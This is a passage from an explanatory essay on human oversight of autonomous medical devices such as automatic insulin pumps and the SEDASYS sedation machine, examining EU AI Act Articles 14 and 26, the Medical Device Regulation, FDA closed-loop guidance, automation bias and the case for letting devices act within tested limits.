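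People also know things that the device doesn't. Paracetamol makes some glucose sensors, mostly older ones, read too high. Suppose a woman has taken some for a headache, and her sensor shows 13.0 mmol/L when her blood is really at 9.0. With the settings from the dinner example (a target of 6.0, and one unit of insulin for every 2.0 above it), the pump works out this correction:

dose = (13.0 − 6.0) ÷ 2.0 = 3.5 units

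true glucose afterwards = 9.0 − 3.5 × 2.0 = 2.0 mmol/L

That is a dangerous low. The right dose was 1.5 units. If she remembers the tablets and can refuse the dose, she prevents the harm. A careful manufacturer could warn about paracetamol in advance, but the argument is about causes of error that nobody has identified yet. Its weakness is that patients can also refuse correct doses. A frightened patient may stop her insulin because of an accurate reading.

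Accountability is another reason to have a person who can override the device. If a nurse could have stopped a treatment and didn't, the family can ask her why, and she may have a good answer. Without someone who could have stopped it, the family may get only a test report showing that the device does well on average. Liability law decides who pays, but many patients also want an explanation from someone who could have acted. An override button that the nurse has no time to use mainly gives the hospital someone to blame, so this argument holds only if she can really intervene.

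### Who holds this view, and how strictly

The World Health Organization's guidance on AI for health includes human autonomy among its principles, meaning that people should stay in control of medical decisions. Tambone and colleagues also cite the guidance for its principles on safety, transparency and accountability. The autonomy principle doesn't specify who should be in control or when, so a clinic that sets a pump's limits once a year could claim to satisfy it.

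Doctors' organisations give the job of overseeing the device to a physician. The American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" to stress that the technology assists people and does not replace them. The World Medical Association, which represents national medical associations, uses the same term in the title of its statement on AI in medical care. The term suits a system that gives a doctor a recommendation and leaves the decision to them, but it suits a pump at home much less well, because the pump acts between appointments, when a doctor may not be available.

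Tambone and colleagues want the overseer to be competent as well as present, and to have what they call epistemic independence, which roughly means that she can reach her own judgement without relying on the machine's. Their paper is conceptual and has no measurements of how often clinicians manage this, but its requirements do rule out the weakest version of the view, in which any person with an override button is enough.

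In the strictest version of this case, which Ebers attributes to some data scientists, regulators would allow only models that people can inherently interpret and ban those whose opacity has no technical solution. But Ebers also cites studies in which opaque systems, such as deep neural networks, were much more accurate than transparent ones. Supporters of a ban therefore have to say how much accuracy patients should give up for it. If an interpretable model for dosing insulin caused twice as many episodes of severe low blood sugar as an opaque one, most patients probably wouldn't want it.

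### Article 14, clause by clause

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer to the strict view than any other law that applies to medical devices. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A medical device counts as high-risk if it both is or uses as a safety component an AI system and must be assessed by a notified body before sale. Notified bodies are independent organisations that check products against EU law. The Act calls the manufacturer the "provider" and the person or organisation using the system the "deployer", unless the use is personal.

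The European Commission's *Article 14*, as consolidated in July 2026, requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. It covers foreseeable misuse as well as proper use. A pump maker would have to consider the user who enters 60 grams of carbohydrate, takes the insulin and then falls asleep without eating.

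The third paragraph bases oversight measures on the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build the measures into the device, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or both. For a hospital pump, the maker might build in a dose limit and instruct the hospital to have a nurse review the dose history every two hours.

The fourth paragraph lists five things that overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Under point (a), they must understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and be able to monitor it for anomalies. The maker of the insulin pump could tell users that it never tested the model in pregnancy, and have the pump display an alert when glucose is repeatedly far from the forecast. The clause doesn't require an explanation of each dose. An opaque model could comply if its users know where it tends to fail, so on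 this point the law requires less than the strict view does.

Under point (b), overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, particularly with systems that give recommendations for people to act on. The requirement therefore applies more to a pump with a confirm button than to one that doses automatically. But it requires only awareness, and a user who is fully aware of the bias may still tap "yes" without looking.

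Point (c) requires that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly. A user who sees "6.5 units" on a screen may not know whether that is the whole dose or a correction to add to her usual one. If it is the whole dose and she adds it to her usual one, she could end up in hospital. The clause mentions interpretation tools but doesn't require any, so the maker need not show her the other doses the model evaluated.

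Point (d) lets overseers decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Insulin is difficult to reverse once delivered. Suppose the pump delivers 1.5 units a minute, so a dose of 6.5 units takes a little over four minutes. A woman who notices the mistake after two minutes can cancel the remaining 3.5 units, but the other 3 are already under her skin, and she can only counter them by eating sugar. With a pump like this, a warning before delivery protects her better than a button that cancels a dose already under way.

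Under point (e), overseers must be able to intervene or interrupt the system, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. Unlike a saw, which is safe when it is off, an insulin pump has no single safe state. If the user's glucose is falling fast, the pump should deliver nothing. But pump users usually have no long-acting insulin in their bodies, so several hours without any insulin can make them dangerously ill. A single stop button might seem to satisfy the clause but could still hurt someone. The maker probably needs two controls, one that suspends all insulin for a short time and another that switches off the model and returns to a fixed background rate.

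### The Act does not require approval of each treatment

None of these five points requires a person to confirm a treatment before the device delivers it. The drafters did include a confirmation rule in the fifth paragraph, but it applies only to certain systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other bodily features, not to medical devices. Under that rule, at least two competent people must separately verify and confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

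*The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026), a legal analysis, shows how the rest of the Article applies to software that acts alone. Its example is a program that reads prostate MRI scans. If the program finds with high confidence that a scan shows no significant cancer, its output becomes the final diagnosis, and radiologists see only the remaining cases. The oversight duties that would apply include enabling staff to interpret, override and interrupt the system, but the paper doesn't list a duty to confirm each negative result.

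So an automatic insulin pump can comply with Article 14 while its user sleeps. Like the standards committees, the Act matches oversight to risk and autonomy, using the words "commensurate" and "proportionate". It goes further by naming abilities that a person must have and making them a legal requirement. A supporter of the strict view could still object that "as appropriate" lets a manufacturer argue that one of the five abilities doesn't apply to its product, and the Act gives no test for deciding when that argument succeeds.

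### Who oversees a pump at home

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions. It remains free to organise its own staff and resources. A night nurse on a hospital ward who has the knowledge and authority to stop a pump, but has thirty patients, arguably lacks the support that the article requires.

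Only 26% of hospital representatives surveyed in an EU-commissioned study felt prepared for these duties, according to Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) in *The EU AI Act*. They also note that breaches of the high-risk obligations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, so hospitals have some reason to take the requirement for "support" seriously.

This arrangement does not work at home, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using a system for a personal, non-professional activity. Guidance by the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and Artificial Intelligence Board, MDCG (2025), warns against treating "deployer" as a synonym for "user", which in device law includes lay people. A woman who wears her own pump, or a father who manages his daughter's pump in the evening, is a user but not a deployer.

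| Where the pump is in use | Possible deployer | Person best placed to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital ward | The hospital | The nurse on duty |
| School | The school, if staff manage the pump as part of their work | The school nurse |
| Home | Nobody, or perhaps the clinic | The patient or a parent, if awake |

The clinic has a better claim to be the deployer if it sets the pump's limits and watches the readings remotely than if it only wrote the prescription. The Act doesn't say how much involvement is enough. If there is no deployer, nobody has a duty under Article 26 to train or support an overseer. It also becomes uncertain whether the maker must enable the five abilities in Article 14, because that duty requires the provider to supply the system "to the deployer" in a way that enables them. The general duty in the article's first paragraph doesn't include that phrase, so the maker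 must still design the pump so that people can oversee it. A sensible maker would treat the patient as the overseer and test the controls on patients.

The Act also gives the patient few rights. Ebers criticizes it for setting no duties towards the people a system affects, and he finds that they have only two rights, to complain to an authority and to receive an explanation of a decision. The right to an explanation may not help the patient, because it covers the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and a pump qualifies as high-risk by another route. The duty in Article 26 to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system is also limited to Annex III uses.

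### What the device regulation adds

The EU already had a law for medical devices, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), usually known as the Medical Device Regulation or MDR, but it contains no express duty of human oversight. Hogan Lovells' *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices* confirms this, and Shojaei and colleagues found only a partial equivalent, in a clause on electronic and software devices. Ebers cites that clause for its requirement that software be repeatable and reliable and perform as intended, which a device could meet without anyone overseeing it. For products that lay people use, the MDR adds that the user should, where appropriate, be able to verify that the device will work as intended at the time of use. This helps the woman at home a little, but checking that a pump works does not enable her to question a dose.

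The MDR controls automatic treatment mainly through how closely a notified body must examine it before sale. It sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest risk to highest. Under Rule 11, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default, in IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and in III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. A phone app that suggests insulin doses would fall under this rule, and its maker would have to consider how much harm its worst suggestion could do.

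Rule 22 puts powered treatment devices in class III if they have a built-in diagnostic function that significantly determines how the device manages the patient. Its examples are closed-loop systems and automated external defibrillators. Software that drives a device takes the device's class, so the trained model inside an automatic pump is also in class III. Devices that act on their own findings, without a human decision, therefore face a stricter examination before use. People who would let devices act alone within tested limits want something similar. The AI Act adds supervision during use.

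### Applying the two laws together

Under the MDCG's non-binding guidance, MDCG 2025-6, the MDR and the AI Act apply together and complement each other. A device's class under the MDR determines whether it is high-risk under the AI Act, and the AI Act never changes that class. AI devices in class IIa or above are high-risk, except those a hospital builds for its own use under the MDR's exemption. A hospital that wrote its own dosing software would therefore not have to comply with Article 14, even if a commercial maker of the same program would. Manufacturers can put the evidence for both laws into one set of technical documents, and the assessment follows the MDR's procedure.

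The guidance calls for built-in constraints that the system can't override. For the insulin pump, that would mean keeping the dose cap outside the part that learns. The guidance also allows manufacturers to count human oversight as a risk control measure within the MDR's order of priority, which matches the one in ISO 14971. A manufacturer with a thorough risk file has therefore already done some of the work for Article 14.

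MDCG advises that during critical parts of an operation, the software of a highly autonomous surgical device should not allow human intervention that would leave the patient at risk. This conflicts with the strict view that a person should always be able to stop the device. A surgeon who halts a robot with a blood vessel half closed may do more harm than the robot would have done by finishing. Someone who holds the strict view could reply that a device needing such a lockout shouldn't be on the market, or could accept a short delay until the vessel is safe. Accepting the delay seems more reasonable, and it fits Article 14, which provides for a halt "in a safe state" rather than an instant one.

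The guidance does not resolve one of Ebers's objections. He noted in 2024 that neither law has a clause deciding which one prevails in a conflict. For instance, the MDR requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible, while the AI Act refers to an appropriate balance in choosing measures. Manufacturers can apply both laws when the requirements are compatible, but a manufacturer that finds a real conflict still has to choose between them.

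### Dates and a reform still in progress

Makers of insulin pumps don't have to comply with Article 14 yet. The EU had planned to apply the high-risk duties to products such as medical devices from August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, and according to the law firm CMS, the duties will now apply to these products from 2 August 2028.

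The negotiators also tried to reduce overlap. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026), drawing on the announcements of the deal in May, explains that machinery received a full exemption from direct application of the AI Act, while medical devices received a narrower concession. For devices, the European Commission may use implementing acts to limit the AI Act's requirements where device law already has similar ones. Since the MDR has no express duty of human oversight, the oversight requirement in Article 14 should be among the hardest to remove this way.

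A separate reform could take devices out of most of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 16 December, would simplify the device regulations and move them within the Act's Annex I. Osborne Clarke's *EU MDR and IVDR poised to remain main framework for medical AI* (2026) describes this as a move from Section A to Section B, where only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly. The Commission could then write AI requirements under device law, taking account of the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Those requirements might repeat the Act's human oversight rules almost word for word, or weaken them. The proposal would also lower the risk class of some software, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026), and software that no longer needed a notified body would drop out of the high-risk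 category.

After the May deal, Hogan Lovells expected the two laws to keep applying in parallel, but that is now less certain. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the European Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on the reform on 3 December 2026. Its members support removing requirements that appear in both laws and want the Commission to propose rules for AI devices through delegated acts. They also want health institutions to have rules on documentation and on human oversight of high-risk devices, which would presumably cover some of what Article 26 covers. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) had announced a parliamentary vote for December. Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a final text.

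Manufacturers also need to know whether their product is high-risk. The Commission published draft guidelines on this and took comments until 23 June 2026. In *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026), the lawyer Nils Lölfing gives AI that regulates dosing in an infusion pump as an example of a safety component. The omnibus narrowed that term to exclude functions that only assist users or improve performance, as long as their failure creates no risk to health or safety. This exception doesn't cover a model that sets insulin doses, but it probably covers a feature that reminds the user to order new sensors.

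The guidelines deal with which devices the duties cover, and a manufacturer would normally look to a European standard for how to fulfil them. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing standards for the AI Act, including one on human oversight, and CMS gives delayed standards as one reason for the postponement. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14. Until the European standard is ready, each manufacturer has to decide what "effectively" means for its device without knowing whether the notified body will agree.

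### A power to override that nobody uses

Critics of Article 14 doubt that a legal power to override will change what people do. If a pump asks its user to confirm six doses a day, or 2,190 a year, and one in a thousand is wrong, she will see about two wrong doses a year. With so few errors to find, she will learn that checking is a waste of time, and telling her about automation bias will not change those numbers. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a policy has to allow for people's tendency to take shortcuts. It takes up the researcher Ben Green's proposal to move from individual to institutional oversight, in which an organisation must justify and evaluate a system and submit it to democratic review before anyone relies on it.

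The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. It also argues that authorities will find the awareness requirement hard to enforce. A pump maker can write a good warning, but it doesn't control how many patients the night nurse has or how many other alarms are sounding on the ward.

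The drafters' reply is mostly in the wording of Articles 14 and 26. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", so a button that nobody could use in time should not meet the requirement. Its second paragraph directs oversight particularly at the risks that remain despite the Act's other requirements, including those on accuracy and robustness, so the drafters did not expect a tired person to be the only protection. Article 26 makes the deployer responsible for the overseers' competence, training, authority and support, which covers much of the context that the critics have in mind.

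This is a reasonable answer for a hospital. An inspector can check staffing and training records, ask a nurse to show how she would stop the pump, and hold the hospital to account if she can't. When the patient is asleep at home, there is no one for an inspector to assess, so the answer depends almost entirely on what the manufacturer built into the pump.

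## The case for letting a device act alone within tested limits

A pump user who is asleep can't question a dose or stop it. People who would let devices act alone within tested limits want manufacturers to design the pump so that her safety doesn't depend on waking her, rather than give it a louder alarm. They accept that the pump will sometimes choose badly, but argue that in some settings a person checking each treatment would choose badly more often or notice a mistake too late.

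### When a human check makes treatment less safe

The trade body COCIR argued in 2021 that reducing risk as far as possible may sometimes require taking the human out of the loop. It lists awareness, time and a means of acting as the requirements for intervention. If one is missing, it argues, a person who is nominally in control can do little good and may do harm by stepping in without knowing what state the device is in.

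Its example is a robot for eye surgery. As a rough illustration with invented speeds, suppose an instrument starts to drift towards the retina at 1 millimetre per second. Even a surgeon who is paying full attention and has a stop button would act too late, because if she needs a quarter of a second to see the drift and react, the instrument will move 0.25 mm, about the thickness of the retina. A robot that reacts in a hundredth of a second will stop it after 0.01 mm.

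COCIR would instead rely partly on later reviews, which could form part of the follow-up studies that EU manufacturers carry out after sale. A review of 2,000 operations might show that the robot does slightly worse in very short-sighted eyes, which no surgeon would notice from her own twenty cases. The review would come too late to help the patients already affected.

Even with plenty of time, a person who can reject treatments will reject some good ones. Suppose a pump proposes 10,000 doses, of which 20 are wrong, and its user catches 10 of the wrong ones. If she also worsens 1% of the 9,980 correct doses, she introduces about 100 errors. Her override reduces the number of errors only if she worsens fewer than about one correct dose in 1,000. The override is still worth having, though, if each of the 10 errors she prevents would have put her in hospital and each of the 100 she introduces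 leaves her glucose a little high for an afternoon. A manufacturer therefore needs to know how often users worsen correct doses, as well as how often they catch wrong ones.

COCIR's members sell medical devices, and its paper also concludes that AI in healthcare needs no new regulatory framework, so they would benefit if regulators accepted its argument. The paper uses the eye robot as an example of what "may" be safer, but gives no accident figures. COCIR also acknowledges, against its own case, that automation can lead to loss of skill, or can require more training and more highly skilled staff than manual work does. If a robot rarely fails, the surgeon watching it gets little practice, and after five years she may be a poor substitute when it does fail.

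### Automatic control under US guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised devices that treat patients without anyone approving each dose. These decisions concern particular devices, so they don't show that the FDA shares COCIR's view of human control. The FDA also warns about automation as well as describing its benefits.

FDA's nonbinding guidance *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers closed-loop devices, including ventilators that change the oxygen supply, systems that infuse drugs to hold blood pressure steady, and automatic insulin pumps. The agency recognises that automatic control can help where manual control would be too slow, and can spare staff many small adjustments. It also expects new hazards, such as flawed algorithms and users who trust the device too much.

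A device should have what FDA calls entrance criteria, the information it needs before it begins automatic control. An insulin pump, for example, might not start until it has a valid glucose reading and a record of recent doses. When automatic control ends, the device should give the user the information needed to manage the patient safely. It should also show clearly which mode it is in, because someone who thinks the pump is still adjusting her insulin won't adjust it herself.

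FDA describes a fallback mode for a device whose sensor comes loose while it is delivering a drug. The device can alert the user and continue at a fixed rate. Its screen should show how much drug the patient has received, the history of vital signs, why the mode changed and how to solve the problem. Before automatic control resumes, the device should prompt the user to enter any treatment given in the meantime. Otherwise it might give another dose while an earlier one is still acting. ISO's draft listed the hand-off to the user as an example of information for safety, but FDA expects the manufacturer to design and test it.

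The agency also suggests limits on how much treatment the device can deliver, how fast the rate can change, and how much can accumulate over time. The running total should include treatment that the body hasn't yet responded to. This last limit is especially useful for insulin, because a pump that used only the current glucose reading could give dose after dose while the first was still taking effect.

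FDA warns that when a device controls a vital sign well, it can hide a patient's decline. Suppose a patient is bleeding internally, and a machine keeps his blood pressure normal by infusing more and more drug. Without the machine, his falling pressure would have brought a nurse to the bed, but now the pressure alarm stays silent. FDA therefore recommends showing how much treatment the device has been giving, with alarms where necessary. The nurse can then see that the patient needs three times as much drug as he did an hour ago.

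Where the instructions tell a user to recognise an unsafe condition and intervene, FDA wants human factors testing to show that this controls the risk adequately. Human factors testing means watching representative users try to do the job. Participants should have the same training that real users will get, and the tests should look for complacency and automation bias. Simulation may not be enough, since some mistakes appear only in real use. This recommendation should appeal to both sides of the argument, because a manufacturer can't rely on an override that nobody manages to use, or dismiss human intervention as useless without checking whether people succeed.

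Manufacturers rely heavily on simulated patients to test the automatic part. The FDA accepts that animal and clinical studies can't cover every relevant situation, so a manufacturer can connect the real pump to a computer model of a body and vary the meals, sensor errors and insulin sensitivity. The test model generally differs from the simpler one used to design the controller, which is a sensible precaution because a controller that performs well under its designer's assumptions may have been fitted to them too closely.

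The guidance makes no specific recommendations on machine learning. Manufacturers should describe a learned controller, its training and its data, explain how the patients in the data resemble the intended users, and discuss their test plans with FDA. A company with a trained insulin model can use the advice on limits and fallback modes, but must work out with the agency how to test the learned part.

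### Rules for automatic insulin dosing

Insulin controllers have their own binding rules. In December 2019, FDA authorised Control-IQ, a program from Tandem Diabetes Care that calculates insulin doses and commands a connected pump to deliver them. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) added the conditions of that decision to federal regulations. An interoperable controller can work with sensors and pumps from other companies if they meet the specifications.

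The US places controllers of this type in class II, the middle of its three risk classes. Later manufacturers can therefore reach the market faster by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The EU places closed-loop systems in its highest risk class, so the same pump could face quite a different review there.

Instead of requiring class III approval, FDA imposes special controls, which are requirements written for this type of device. The manufacturer must provide clinical data from the intended patients in realistic situations and a human factors study showing that intended users can operate the controller safely. It can recommend the controller for children only if there is evidence that they can use it safely. The labelling must report how often severe low blood sugar and other serious events occurred in the manufacturer's study. FDA can also require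 data collection after sale to look for rare harms.

Other controls cover the times when nobody is watching. The controller must keep treatment safe if it loses contact with the sensor or pump, and the manufacturer must test what happens during and after the interruption. The controller must also record its commands, malfunctions, alarms, users' acknowledgements of those alarms, and lost connections. Periodic review relies heavily on this record, and so do investigations of individual incidents. If a patient has severely low blood sugar at four in the morning, an investigator can use the record to find out whether the controller ordered too much insulin or the pump failed to stop when commanded.

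None of these controls requires users to approve each dose. Users receive training, which the manufacturer must also plan for healthcare providers. The rules make users responsible for operating the system without making its safety depend on their checking every decision.

The Omnipod 5, a tubeless insulin pump, shows how a fallback can work. After 20 minutes without sensor data, it enters a limited mode, according to a clearance summary on the Innolitics website. It then delivers no more than the background insulin programmed in advance, and it returns to full automatic control when a valid reading arrives. The user can sleep through this. Her input still helps at other times, such as before exercise, when she can select a setting that reduces insulin and temporarily raises the glucose target to 150 mg/dL (8.3 mmol/L). If she forgets, the pump can respond to the exercise only once her glucose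 starts to fall.

### SEDASYS, a sedation machine with a person beside it

Johnson & Johnson's SEDASYS system gave propofol, a sedative, to patients having a colonoscopy or an examination of the upper digestive tract. Its regulator and its customers both had to decide how many people the automated treatment still needed. Propofol takes effect and wears off quickly, but too much can make a patient unconscious and stop her breathing. The drug's US label limits its use to people trained in general anaesthesia. The company wanted the doctor performing the examination and a nurse to be able to give it with the machine's help.

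FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2013) describes how the work was divided between clinician and machine. The clinician entered a dose rate. The machine calculated a first dose from that rate and the patient's weight, delivered it over three minutes, and then continued at the chosen rate. Meanwhile, it tracked her oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. At intervals it also prompted her, by voice and by vibrating a handset, to press a button. If she didn't respond, the machine limited any increase in the dose rate.

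When the patient's blood oxygen fell to 92%, SEDASYS paused the sedative and later restarted it at a lower rate. If she stopped breathing or her oxygen fell further, it stopped the drug and would not restart until a clinician told it to. It didn't do this for low blood pressure, because the cause might be a fainting reflex rather than the sedative, and a doctor had to judge which. So SEDASYS could hold back treatment by itself, but it needed a clinician to set the rate or raise it. A clinician could also press a button to give a small extra dose, even during an alarm, though the machine would warn against it if the alarm concerned oxygen or breathing.

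The main trial randomised 1,000 patients in 2007 to SEDASYS or to the usual sedation, a benzodiazepine with an opioid. In both groups, nurses gave the sedation under the direction of the doctor performing the examination. The main measure combined how far a patient's oxygen saturation fell below 90% with how long it stayed there. If the score multiplies the two, 20 seconds at 85% would score 5 × 20 = 100.

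| Result | SEDASYS | Usual sedation |
|---|---|---|
| Average oxygen score, colonoscopy | 17.8 | 98.8 |
| Average oxygen score, upper examination | 38.6 | 60.2 |
| Average recovery time after colonoscopy | 2.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Patients sedated more deeply than intended | 12 of 496 (2.4%) | 5 of 504 (1.0%) |

The oxygen result was clearly better for colonoscopy, but the difference in the upper examinations could have been chance. There were only 17 cases of deep sedation in total, so that difference could also be partly chance, but the FDA treated it as a safety problem. A patient who is too deeply sedated may need someone to keep her airway open, which the machine couldn't do.

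The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from automation. It compared patients who had the machine and propofol with patients who had neither, so the quick recovery may be mostly due to the drug. No group received propofol by hand from an anaesthetist. Clinicians also gave at least one extra dose in 77% of the colonoscopies that the FDA analysed, and extra doses made up about a quarter of the propofol.

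In May 2009, an advisory panel voted 8 to 2 for conditional approval of SEDASYS, a computer-assisted system for propofol sedation. The FDA still rejected it, and the company appealed, according to AORN's *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System*. The agency was worried about deep sedation, and nobody had shown that the proposed training prepared non-anaesthetists to deal with it. The FDA approved SEDASYS in May 2013, after the company added a training programme from an independent body and accepted restrictions on where hospitals could use the machine.

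Approval covered only the two types of examination, in adults who were healthy or had mild disease. One trained member of the team had to manage the sedation and take no part in the procedure. An anaesthesia professional also had to be on site and immediately available. Jeffrey Apfelbaum, a former president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists, complained in an article by Gapinski (2016) that this wording was unclear. It could have meant in the room, a few minutes away or somewhere in the building, and the difference matters if a patient stops breathing.

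FDA planned to use two studies to decide whether the anaesthesia professional could eventually leave. One would follow 866 patients and record whether staff responded to every alarm. A single confirmed failure to respond could keep the restriction in place. The other would enrol 7,430 patients to test whether anaesthesia staff had to rescue fewer than one in 1,000, and two rescues would be enough to fail the test. If the true rate were one in 1,000, a study of that size would average about seven rescues and have about a 0.5% chance of seeing one or none. This is an unusually clear standard for removing a layer of human oversight, and regulators could use something like it for other devices. FDA lists both studies as terminated, so they did not settle whether the professional could leave.

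Johnson & Johnson withdrew SEDASYS in March 2016. Sales had been poor, and Outpatient Surgery's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System* quotes the company as saying that it wanted to invest in areas with higher growth. Gapinski reported that the company denied safety played a part. Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016) partly attributes the slow uptake to a campaign by the American Society of Anesthesiologists. The society's members stood to lose work, but they also had reason to know the risks of propofol.

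Payment rules also discouraged clinics from switching to SEDASYS. Sedation with the machine cost $150 to $200 per patient, compared with $600 to $2,000 for an anaesthesia professional. But insurers typically paid the professional separately, while the clinic had to cover the machine's supplies out of its fixed fee for the examination. A clinic that switched would therefore save the insurer at least $600 per patient and lose at least $150 itself. It might also have paid up to $200,000 for the machine, which it could use only on its healthier patients.

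Users' experience with SEDASYS varied. Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle used it in more than 8,000 procedures, and its head of gastroenterology told Gapinski that efficiency and patient satisfaction had improved. Loma Linda University Medical Center in California first used it for every eligible colonoscopy patient, then only for people who were hard to sedate, because of the cost of supplies and the longer set-up. A manager of anaesthesia services elsewhere said that some clinics wanted to use it instead of an anaesthesia provider, which the approval didn't allow.

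The SEDASYS case shows how oversight conditions can remove the reason for buying a device. If a hospital must keep an anaesthetist nearby, it loses some of the saving it expected from the machine. The evidence is too thin to prove, as people sometimes claim, that doctors won't accept automation or that a safe machine failed because of professional self-interest. Poor sales don't show that the machine was dangerous, and we can't tell from 8,000 procedures at a satisfied hospital how often it would have needed an anaesthetist's help. SEDASYS also never treated patients alone, and its dosing followed programmed rules, so it is weak evidence about a trained model that selects treatment unsupervised.

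### Software that only gives advice

US law exempts some medical software from device regulation if a professional can check the basis for its recommendations. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software must meet four conditions to qualify. It must not analyse medical images or signals from sensors and diagnostic tests. It must work with medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines. Its recommendations must be for a health professional, not a patient. The professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

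A program that suggests a starting dose of insulin from a patient's weight and kidney function could avoid FDA's device requirements if it shows the doctor the guideline and the arithmetic. In its 2022 guidance, FDA generally did not exempt software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. In its January 2026 guidance, FDA says it intends not to enforce the requirements against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions, including that the doctor can review how it reached its answer.

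This change doesn't help the maker of an automatic insulin pump, because the pump analyses a sensor signal, serves a patient, and delivers insulin instead of recommending it. An explanation on the screen wouldn't make the pump exempt, since the user might read it only after the pump had delivered the insulin. If a company put the same dosing formula into a program for doctors and into a pump, only the program might escape regulation.

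The exemption fits the strict view of oversight well, since it gives lighter treatment to software that a competent person can check. But it depends on whether the software is intended to let doctors check its suggestions, not on whether they do. A doctor who accepts forty suggestions a day without opening the explanation provides no more protection than a pump user who is asleep. Unlike the maker of the exempt software, the pump's maker has to produce evidence about what happens when nobody checks.

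### Testing people and models together

In October 2021, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. Under one of them, when a model has a person in the loop, developers should focus on how well the person and the model perform together, not only on how well the model performs alone. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which regulators coordinate their rules, took up the principles in its own document in January 2025.

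Suppose a model alone picks the wrong dose in 2 cases out of 100, and a nurse alone does so in 6. If the nurse reviews the model's choices, the errors might fall to 1 because she catches half of the model's mistakes, or rise to 4 because she overrides some good doses. The hospital can't tell which from the separate error rates, so it needs to test the nurse using the model on an ordinary shift. If her review makes the results worse, removing her approval step becomes easier to defend, although the hospital would still want someone to respond when the device fails.

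In September 2025, the MHRA set up a national commission to recommend a new framework for regulating AI in healthcare, with its report due in 2026. The commission asked for evidence on how to keep patients safe as AI systems change, and on how regulators, companies, healthcare organisations and individuals should share responsibility. Both questions matter for devices that act alone, because someone needs a clear duty to check the results when nobody approves each treatment.

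### Hazards that nobody foresaw

A critic can object that testing a device within known limits protects patients only from problems that somebody thought of. FDA warned that the first insulin controller could still make wrong calculations or deliver insulin late even after its reliability had been assessed, MobiHealthNews reported. Clinical trials are also too small to find rare hazards. If 1,000 patients use a pump and none comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, or about 300 people among 100,000 users.

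SEDASYS had a problem of this kind. *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*, an entry in a database run by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, records a May 2015 recall in the most serious US category. The company had tested the machine's electrical safety, software and alarms, but hospital staff had damaged the control unit's plastic by using cleaning methods that weren't in the instructions.

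Supporters of autonomous treatment can reply that a good limit works even when its designer hasn't foreseen the cause of an error. Take the woman whose sensor read 13.0 mmol/L instead of 9.0 because of paracetamol, and whose 3.5-unit correction would have taken her down to 2.0. If her pump had a cap of 2 units on any single correction, the result would have been:

glucose afterwards = 9.0 − 2 × 2.0 = 5.0 mmol/L

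The cap would have protected her even if nobody at the company had heard of the paracetamol problem. But on a day when her glucose really was 13.0, the same cap would leave her at 9.0 until a later correction. A cap on single doses also doesn't stop a model from giving slightly too much insulin every hour, so the pump needs a limit on accumulated insulin as well.

A person at the bedside may not foresee the hazard either. An attentive nurse could have noticed a cracked case on one SEDASYS machine, but she would have had trouble seeing that a cleaning method was damaging machines in other hospitals. The manufacturer was better placed to find that pattern and recall the machines. But a woman who remembers taking paracetamol has information that the company lacks and can't get tonight by reviewing last month's data.

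The reply therefore works best where a limit can keep an unexpected error survivable and the manufacturer looks for errors soon afterwards. It works badly for treatments in which one wrong action can kill, because a cap low enough to be safe may be too low to be useful. Slow review also weakens it, since a manufacturer that stores every alarm but examines them once a year could leave a fault in thousands of pumps for months.

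## Do patients do better when the device chooses?

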